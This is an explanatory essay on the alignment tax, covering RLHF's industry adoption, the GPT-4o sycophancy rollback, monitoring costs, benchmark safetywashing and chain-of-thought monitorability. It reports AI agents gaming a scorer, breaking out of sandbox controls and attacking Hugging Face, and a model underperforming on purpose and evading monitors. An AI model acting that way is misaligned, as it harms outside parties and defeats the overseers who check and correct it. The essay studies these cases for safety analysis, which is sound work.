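Measurements of the alignment tax show how large it is, but not whether companies will accept it. The best evidence on that is what they did with RLHF once it was ready for products. OpenAI made it standard in early 2022, and its main competitors were using it by the middle of 2023.

### From one company to the industry

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own software. Customers had been using test versions for more than a year. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product. OpenAI warned that developers would be less likely to adopt alignment techniques that made models worse at tasks people care about.

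Ouyang and colleagues made the same prediction in their InstructGPT paper. They thought developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, which would leave future, highly capable systems unaligned. They considered their results good news because RLHF was cheap. For the tasks OpenAI's customers had, they judged that spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models.

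OpenAI had already adopted RLHF when it made this prediction, so the test was whether other companies would. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., July 2023) described RLHF as a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's language model. DeepSeek later used preference rewards for the open-ended part of R1's training. No law or agreement between developers required any of this.

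These were not all independent decisions. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models, later moved to DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek are better evidence that companies will adopt the method even without employees who helped invent it.

The prediction could have failed, since Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. If they had been right, no company could have afforded RLHF. Its spread therefore supports the claims that low-tax alignment methods exist and that companies will adopt them. However, companies may have wanted RLHF only because it made their products better, and it may be the wrong method for stronger systems.

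### Did anyone pay for alignment?

If alignment has a negative tax, meaning it adds more value than it costs, a company will adopt it even if it expects to bear none of the harm it prevents. Suppose RLHF costs 10 and raises a product's value from 100 to 130. A company with no interest in safety still gains 20, so its use of RLHF doesn't show whether it would have paid even 1 for safety alone.

RLHF seems to have made language models more competitive. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models, and Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that they probably would have done so even if the company had spent a lot of extra computation on the base models' answers. He adds that this preference doesn't account for content restrictions and other safeguards, which may have a positive alignment tax.

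Customers mainly got a model that followed instructions, which a company could want for purely commercial reasons. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

How much RLHF itself contributed to sales is less clear. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written in January, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) thought RLHF wasn't very important to revenue yet, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious problems in cruder ways. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

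They had two comparisons to argue over, neither of them clean:

- OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on written demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the improvement was modest, and gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design and easy access. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also differ in their pretraining data.
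- Microsoft's Bing Chat, known as Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. He took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Companies had a strong commercial reason to use RLHF if Habryka is right, and a weaker one if Christiano is right. In the second case, the industry adopted it anyway, perhaps because it was also cheap. Christiano expected developers to adopt RLHF eventually, whatever alignment researchers did. In a reply on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said that if they didn't, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. Adoption didn't depend on anyone's concern about misaligned AI under either view.

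A safeguard that customers don't want is a better test of willingness to pay. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and more users. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, which would have attracted users even if all three products had the same restrictions.

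The comparison fits Leike's view that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. But OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with the restrictions, so it was willing to risk losing some customers. It may have done so to protect its reputation, which is another reason to accept a tax, but only for safety measures that the public notices. Nobody has measured how many customers OpenAI lost because of the restrictions, so the example doesn't show how high a tax it would have accepted.

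### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Christiano never thought simple RLHF would be enough for every future system. He worried that a system's actions would be difficult to judge, and that a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He thought these problems might make simple versions totally unworkable, but didn't know whether that would happen before or after AI transformed society.

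He worked on RLHF because the more ambitious methods, such as amplification and debate, also learn from expensive human judgments, and OpenAI couldn't build any of them until it had the simple version working. He had hoped for a prototype of amplification with language models by the end of 2018, but later called that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic.

Christiano also argued that researchers learn more from building a system and watching it fail than from predicting its failures, and that other people are more willing to work on a subtle problem once the basic method exists. By this argument, adopting RLHF is valuable partly because developers can reuse the software and experience. A company that already collects and trains on human judgments would pay less to add AI assistants for the judges than one starting from nothing.

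Critics thought the work had done more harm than good. One objection was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up the development of dangerous systems. A negative tax has this awkward consequence because the commercial benefit that gets a safety method adopted also pays for more AI. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

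Christiano accepted that figure as plausible when Habryka compared it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which it would be 2 to 5%. In the discussion on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had brought it forward by a few days. He also thought that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have been more abrupt. He says these are guesses, and the dispute is largely about how much one product can change an industry.

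Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He doubted that visible faults would have pushed companies toward deeper solutions, since most faults that RLHF can fix also have cruder fixes. His reply is persuasive about research but less so about commercial products, where a company may not look for faults that its customers don't notice.

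Christiano took most seriously the objection that the whole approach can't work, in which case the first step has little value and its success may mislead people. He thought the arguments for this made deception by an advanced system plausible, but weren't strong enough to put its probability at 90% rather than 50%. He also thought that most of the difficulties would arise only above human ability, that nobody knew how far above, and that researchers might be able to improve RLHF fundamentally.

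Christiano defends RLHF without treating its spread as proof that the alignment problem is getting solved. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as a model failing to give users information it has, rather than rely on a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. Casper and colleagues, who surveyed RLHF's limitations, argue for combining several kinds of safeguard. Whether companies will adopt improvements to RLHF as readily as they adopted RLHF itself depends on what the improvements cost and whether customers notice them.

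### When users prefer the worse model

Training on human approval can already produce a model that people like but that serves them badly. Ouyang and colleagues anticipated one form of this in 2022, noting that a company using OpenAI's models might want to maximize the time people spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval.

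In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. The flattering answer takes the lead once their share passes about 43%, and at 50% it wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A developer can therefore train a model that flatters users without intending to, and each increase in the weight may look harmless until the model's behavior changes.

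OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the experts' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It began changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, started withdrawing the update the next day, and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future releases.

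OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, even though users had seemed to want it and it was the better product by the measure OpenAI had used to approve it. That is some evidence that a company will sacrifice some of a product's appeal for alignment, but the circumstances were favorable. The fault was obvious to anyone who used the product, the company's reputation was at stake, and the previous version was ready to put back. These conditions may not hold when a model misleads people in ways they can't detect.

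*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but it won't when they never find out the advice was bad.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. No one had told them to. An internal research model carried out most of the activity.

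OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models.

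Most of the agents' trouble began when they were given tasks they couldn't do and looked for a way to pass anyway. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR found that many of the agents involved had tasks that the test's creators had unintentionally made impossible.

They soon found how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

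The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read only part of the record, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. They worked under an agreement that let OpenAI remove confidential information, but they report that the removals didn't affect their conclusions except where noted.

The GPT-4o update went wrong because users approved of its answers. In the Hugging Face tests, a scorer took the users' place, and the agents tried to produce what they imagined it would reward. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. They knew what OpenAI would probably want, but many gave more weight to succeeding at the task. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and most were not plotting against their developers.

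OpenAI traces some of this to one of the training runs that produced the main model. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more frequent during that run, and the training then reinforced them. The company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security in its technical report, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

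This is weak evidence about RLHF as companies use it in chat assistants. The main model was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran with reduced safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. METR did not examine the safeguards, so both findings come only from OpenAI.

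If they are right, OpenAI had effective safeguards and wasn't using them where it needed them. It had a reason to relax some, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't obviously apply to monitoring, which can run without restricting a model. A company can therefore adopt a safeguard for its customers but leave it out of its own research, where no customer would notice its absence and the most capable models run first.

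The incident is stronger evidence about long tasks. Suppose an agent stays within its permissions in 99.9% of its decisions. It has a 99% chance of never exceeding them in a conversation with ten decisions, but a 37% chance in a task with 1,000. The 99.9% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that decisions are independent, which was not true in July, when agents passed on what they had found and urged one another to continue. The good behavior in short conversations that made RLHF a commercial success is therefore compatible with frequent violations in long tasks.

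OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and is now changing how it rewards agents. New graders assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. They reward the agent for correctly recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training is meant to keep agents within their original task and permissions when they discover new tools or meet persuasive agents.

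Rewarding an agent for stopping can lose honest solutions if nobody knows which tasks are possible. Suppose success earns 1 and stopping earns 0.3. An agent with a 10% chance of getting away with cheating on an impossible task does better to stop, but so does an agent with a 20% chance of honestly solving a hard one. Rewarding stopping only when the agent correctly reports that a task is impossible would avoid this loss, but someone would have to find out which tasks are impossible, and the July test included some without its creators realizing it.

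## The objection that safety always costs capability

Rewarding agents for stopping safely can reduce the number of honest solutions, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in October 2021 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. His essay, *Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI*, is on the reading list of LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax. A dial, in his sense, is a choice that lets a developer make an AI system safer but less capable, or more capable but less safe.

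Byrnes's examples of tradeoffs between safety and capability were how much a system is tested before release, how much humans check its plans, how much access it has to money, computers and the internet, and how strictly it follows laws and customs. He expected some people to choose the less safe settings because they were ambitious, competitive or desperate to solve a problem, and because no insurance makes developers pay for the catastrophes they risk. But he didn't think such a tradeoff was enough reason to reject an alignment method. He would reject one only if a safe system couldn't do what an unsafe one could, even with extra time and money, and was also too weak to help with safety research. For any other method, he wanted to know how much capability would be lost.

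### A restriction can't raise the maximum

A more general argument doesn't depend on examples. Let F be all the plans a system could carry out, S the safe ones among them, and U(x) the usefulness of plan x. Then

max<sub>x ∈ S</sub> U(x) ≤ max<sub>x ∈ F</sub> U(x),

because the best safe plan is itself a member of F. This holds for every task, however good researchers become at alignment. Whatever a safe system can achieve, a system free to use any plan can achieve too, and it may find something better.

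The inequality doesn't give the size of the loss, though. If the best safe plan is worth 99 and the best plan of all is worth 100, the objection and the low-tax thesis are both correct. The inequality also compares only the best possible plans, which no training method reliably finds. Suppose ordinary training finds a plan worth 80, and an alignment method finds a safe one worth 85. The tax is negative until a rival works out which part of the method improved performance and copies only that part. A negative tax therefore lasts only if the part that improves performance doesn't work without the part that makes the plan safe.

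### Acting without review

An agent that needs approval has to wait for it. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour, 1% of them need a person's approval, and each approval takes ten minutes. An hour's work then takes two hours. If better screening sends only 0.1% of actions to a person, the average delay per hour of work falls to six minutes. Some delay remains as long as any harmless action has to wait.

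Automated monitoring avoids most of the waiting but takes computation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company paused internal access, then restored limited access with monitoring of the agent's whole course of action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. Detectors that use little computation examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. If an alarm suggests a serious breach, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

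That is much more than the 1% overhead Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, but those check exchanges for dangerous content, while OpenAI's system investigates what agents do over long tasks. More efficient detectors or a better reason to trust the agent could reduce the 20%.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model that second possibility. The right action depends on circumstances, and an AI with bias b misses it by b, which gives the person it works for a loss of b². The person can instead block the AI and take a fixed default action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default gives an average loss of 9 and the AI's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 4. A person who can't tell which bias the AI has does better to let it act, for an average loss of 8. A person who can tell blocks only the biased AI, which reduces the average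 loss to 4.5. If the AI is certain to be unbiased, the loss is zero.

In this model, the capability lost by restricting an AI results from misalignment and from uncertainty about it. Bergemann and colleagues find that better alignment and better knowledge of the AI's bias each make the other more valuable. A developer who could show that a system was aligned could allow it much more capability, but while the developer is unsure, even a perfectly aligned system loses capability to restrictions.

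### Caution when unsure

A cautious agent asks questions, declines some requests and passes up some opportunities. Some of this caution saves the user time. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its user wants an old database deleted. Asking takes five minutes of the user's time, and a wrong deletion takes 20 hours to repair. Deleting without asking loses an hour on average, so a user who cares only about saving time would still want the question. This supports the reply that an unreliable system is a worse product. If the agent is 99.9% sure, the average loss falls to 1.2 minutes and asking wastes the user's time. Asking anyway is part of the alignment tax, though it may be justified if the deletion could also harm other people.

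Better judgement reduces the loss because the agent is unsure less often. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. A trade-off between caution and helpfulness remains, however. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

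No amount of judgement removes the disadvantage that Kokotajlo pointed out, of obeying a law when breaking it would pay.

### Testing before use

Byrnes accepted that some testing makes a system more capable, because developers learn how it works. Even a developer with no interest in safety would therefore do some testing. Any testing beyond that amount takes up people and computers that could have been used to build the next system.

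Testing and securing its systems recently delayed OpenAI's training considerably. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August 2026, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. Such delays can also let competitors gain ground. Automation can reduce the staff time that testing requires. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, far more than its staff could have supervised one at a time.

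In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, an AI can score below its true ability on a test but not above it. If more capable systems are also better aligned, the developer can give wider permissions to systems that show more ability, and no system has a reason to hide it. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the developer would like to restrict them, so they gain by underperforming. The best policy is then to give every system the same permissions whatever the tests show, and more tests don't help.

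### Using methods people can't follow

Byrnes also observed that an AI can get more done if it is allowed to carry out plans that people don't understand. In Christiano's particle accelerator example, an overseer who can't follow the physics has to reject a design that may be excellent. Amplification and debate could reduce this loss by helping people understand more plans. They could remove it only if every good plan had an explanation that people could check with help. Even then, producing and checking the explanations would take work.

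Reducing the usefulness lost to a safety measure can matter a great deal, even if the loss can't reach zero. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as willing to give up a limited amount of usefulness and choosing the measures that add the most safety within that limit. For example, a developer willing to lose 5% of a product's usefulness couldn't adopt both monitoring that reduces it by 4% and extra testing that reduces it by 3%. Better detectors that cut the loss from monitoring to 2% would let the developer adopt both. Redwood adds that developers don't necessarily choose measures this way, and if they don't, reducing the usefulness lost to a safeguard may not change what they do.

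### The case for a negative tax

Defenders of the low-tax thesis can accept that these trade-offs exist and still expect new methods to improve safety and capability together. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay published on LessWrong in September 2024, takes this position. Its authors had surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The survey is evidence of opinion in the field, but it doesn't measure how alignment affects capability.

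The essay's main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 far more useful than its pretrained model. But as with InstructGPT, the pretrained model is a weak baseline. If the baseline is already a usable system, the comparison excludes both the work of making a model usable, which critics could count against alignment, and the resulting gain, which defenders could count in its favor. One commenter thought RLHF would probably improve capabilities if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. If so, a rival could keep the helpfulness training and drop the harmlessness training.

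The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 reasoning models as evidence that rewarding each step of reasoning improves both capability and safety, since o1 did four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, describes training the company's reasoning models by rewarding the final answer, without punishing anything in the reasoning. The safety gain may have come from the ability to reason before answering.

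Another example from the comments is an agent that thinks through an action's consequences before acting. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, which is a small positive alignment tax. Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while dangerous AI remained easier to build than safe AI, and the essay's authors agreed.

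They place more hope in methods whose useful and safe parts can't be separated. For example, a system might be better at predicting people because it gives weight to their interests. They call the idea speculative and accept that even a system improved by alignment would face trade-offs at the margin. They also warn against "safetywashing", or passing off capability gains as safety.

### What safety benchmarks measure

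Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how easily this can happen. They first gave each language model a general capability score. They collected its results on 12 tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put each test on the same scale. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If B<sub>ij</sub> is the rescaled result of model i on test j, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that test, the score is

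C<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> B<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub>.

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

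| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for overseeing stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment of groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
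| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of dangerous biological knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability, though the result can depend on the choice of measure. For calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

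These figures weaken the case for a negative tax, because a developer could raise many "alignment" scores just by training a larger model. MT-Bench, for instance, rewards answers people prefer, and producing such answers is also what made RLHF commercially attractive. The figures also count against the claim that everything people call safety conflicts with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling alone won't solve. Flattery is a candidate, since the more capable models in the study did worse on it.

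The study doesn't measure the alignment tax. If safety training had lowered every model's capability by the same five points, the rankings and the correlations would be unchanged. To measure the tax, researchers have to compare versions of one model with and without the training, as in the experiments on forgetting and reasoning. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier. In their 2026 survey, Ulurmak and Kurban still found the relationship between capability and robust safety poorly understood, and recommended reporting the two separately.

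### The price of readable reasoning

The clearest current conflict between capability and safety concerns the chain of thought, the text that reasoning models write before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text is informative. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers. A Transformer can return a result to the early layers for more work only by writing it down, so long reasoning has to pass through the text. The text tends to stay readable because the model learned from human writing. On easier tasks, a model could keep harmful reasoning out of the text altogether.

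Developers may have to give up several possible gains to keep the text informative:

- Rewarding short reasoning saves computation, but the model may stop writing down important steps.
- More outcome-based training can improve results, but nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in ordinary language.
- Rewarding good reasoning directly might make the model think better or more safely, but it might also teach the model to write what the grader likes.
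- New designs can do more reasoning internally, without producing any text.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might decline to use such a design, or return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less informative during training. If the earlier version scores 80 on a test and the later one 82, the developer who goes back loses two points and the computation spent in between. Korbak and colleagues would also accept slightly worse monitoring if supervising the reasoning greatly improved alignment. Process supervision, one of the main candidates for aligning models with little loss of capability, may therefore weaken monitoring, another safeguard that sacrifices little capability.

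OpenAI measured one form of this tradeoff in December 2025. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to about 100, then compared how easy they were to monitor at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it took more computation to run, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and didn't count the extra time users would wait. To track monitorability with fewer resources, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an ordinary language model rate how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary thinking it covers.

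Hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders has a drawback too, because the developer then trains with worse information than it has. OpenAI found that monitors limited to a model's actions and answers did far worse than monitors that could read its reasoning. Suppose a grader catches 90% of cheating with the reasoning and 50% without it. Training with the better grader would punish more cheating at first, but the model might learn to cheat without writing about it, and then monitors would also lose the advantage of reading the reasoning.

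OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of recent models during some of their training. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not damage monitoring.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. In studies of the technique, such models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computation. If a rival could save that much, a developer that refused to use the technique would need two to ten times as much computation as the rival, a tax of 100 to 900%. Christiano thought society could perhaps cope with a tax of 100%. OpenAI says it limited its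 use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible, so it has presumably given up some of the possible saving, but it hasn't said how much.

Astra's reasoning is still less informative than Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

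OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in the simulated programming tasks. If those flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less there. It also isn't clear that recurrent depth caused the drop in monitorability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

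The safety experts Kahn interviewed were often less worried about Astra than about what competitors would do next. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. They would have a second commercial reason to do so, because hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on that reasoning.

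## The argument that an aligned project must be slower

A developer that chooses not to hide its model's reasoning mainly needs more computation. Yudkowsky has argued that careful developers also need more time, and a late project can lose a race even if its finished system is as good as any rival's. In 2017 he gave a figure for the delay in a proposition that people could vote on.

### At least half as long again

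The proposition compares two projects that have the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing resources. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. Yudkowsky claims that, in the ordinary case, the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

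Serial time is time on the calendar that a project can't shorten by having more people work at once. If the careless project takes T years, the careful one takes at least

T + min(0.5T, 2).

| Length of the careless project | Minimum extra time for the careful one | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 18 months | 9 months | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 20% |

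The claim is about the usual case, so one project that finished its alignment work quickly wouldn't refute it. A 25% chance of success is also a low standard, and reaching 90% would presumably take longer.

Yudkowsky was answering people who accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but who doubted that aligning one would take much longer than building it. He replied that strict requirements usually add at least half to the development time of anything. Some of his comparisons were:

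- Engineers can't correct some space probes after launch, so they test them exceptionally thoroughly beforehand. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding.
- NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects, through repeated reviews and approvals, at 100 times the usual cost per line.
- The developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, keep their code smaller than that of the larger Linux projects. Yudkowsky guesses that they spend far more than 50% extra time on each feature.
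- Surgeons take longer over people than they would over equally complex operations on large plants, if killing 10% of the plants were acceptable.

These comparisons give more support to the claim that an aligned project would be slower than to the estimate of how much slower. NASA's factor of 100 is a cost, and a project can hire more reviewers without taking 100 times as long. The OpenBSD figure is a guess, and Yudkowsky gives no measured schedule for any of the examples. Some of the extra work would also be necessary without any concern for safety, because a rocket has to avoid exploding to reach orbit. Similarly, a company has to remove some misbehavior from its AI agents for them to finish their tasks.

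The space probe does differ from chat assistants in that it can't be recalled after launch. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days and restore the old one. But if an AI system could resist correction, its developers would have to make it reliable before they switched it on, and that takes the most testing.

Yudkowsky also listed work that he expected a careful project to do and a careless one to skip:

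- The careful project lets its AI improve only small parts of itself that people don't vitally need to understand. Programmers have to build the rest.
- It builds tools for monitoring what the AI is thinking, including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first.
- It keeps large neural networks out of the parts that people must be able to understand and trust.
- It doesn't run the system on rented computers, because it can't trust the company that owns them with the code.
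- It sends every major action through a person, who then limits how fast the system can work.
- Before the AI carries out a plan, staff question it at length about what it expects to happen.
- When something strange happens, the project stops to find out why. It doesn't just try patches until the system runs again.

Some items on this list fit prosaic AI badly. A developer that builds everything from one large neural network can't keep such networks out of the important parts. Other items are now ordinary practice at some companies. OpenAI, for example, uses separate models to monitor its agents, but they run alongside the agents, so they mainly add computation rather than delay.

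Yudkowsky didn't think his argument depended on the particular list. Nobody knows in advance which part of a new system will nearly fail, so a project has to strengthen all of them. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, destroyed in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal that engineers would have singled out for extra work had they known it would fail. He also cited an experiment in which students forecast how long their work would take. Their best-case forecasts were indistinguishable from their ordinary ones, and the work usually took slightly longer than even their worst-case forecasts. An estimate of the alignment delay is likely to be too short in the same way if it includes only the problems people can already name.

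### Discoveries that could force a redesign

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, described how the delay might come about in a list he wrote in July 2017, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company called DeepAI that has used deep learning and reinforcement learning to build a system that is good at general reasoning. If the company didn't care about the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Soares listed 17 kinds of discovery that could make it stop and redesign, rewrite or retrain large parts of the system instead. For example:

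- The company wants an alarm for certain kinds of thought. But the system's thoughts are scattered across many parts, or are in an internal language that changes faster than the monitoring tools can follow.
- The company forbids the system to think about ways of deceiving people, and the system loses its ability to ask the programmers clarifying questions.
- The system can learn a goal only from large amounts of data, and there is no such data for a machine that nobody has ever built.
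- The system pursues goals in all its internal workings, and the company decides that it should act on approval in all of them. If the change is possible at all, it takes a long rebuild.
- Parts of the system that were in balance fall out of balance as it becomes more capable, and one part starts to dominate.
- Outsiders can trick or blackmail the system, and protecting it takes many months.

The approval example is relevant to Christiano's hope that approval-directed agents would require only slightly more resources than goal-directed ones. A company that has already trained a system on outcomes may have to rebuild it to make it approval-directed. The method could therefore add little work for developers who chose it at the start but slow down those who adopt it later.

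Soares presents the items as alternatives, any of which could cause the delay. Suppose each of the 17 has a 10% chance of happening and would delay the project by three months. If they are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 83%, and the expected delay is about five months. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't dismiss the argument just because each item seems unlikely.

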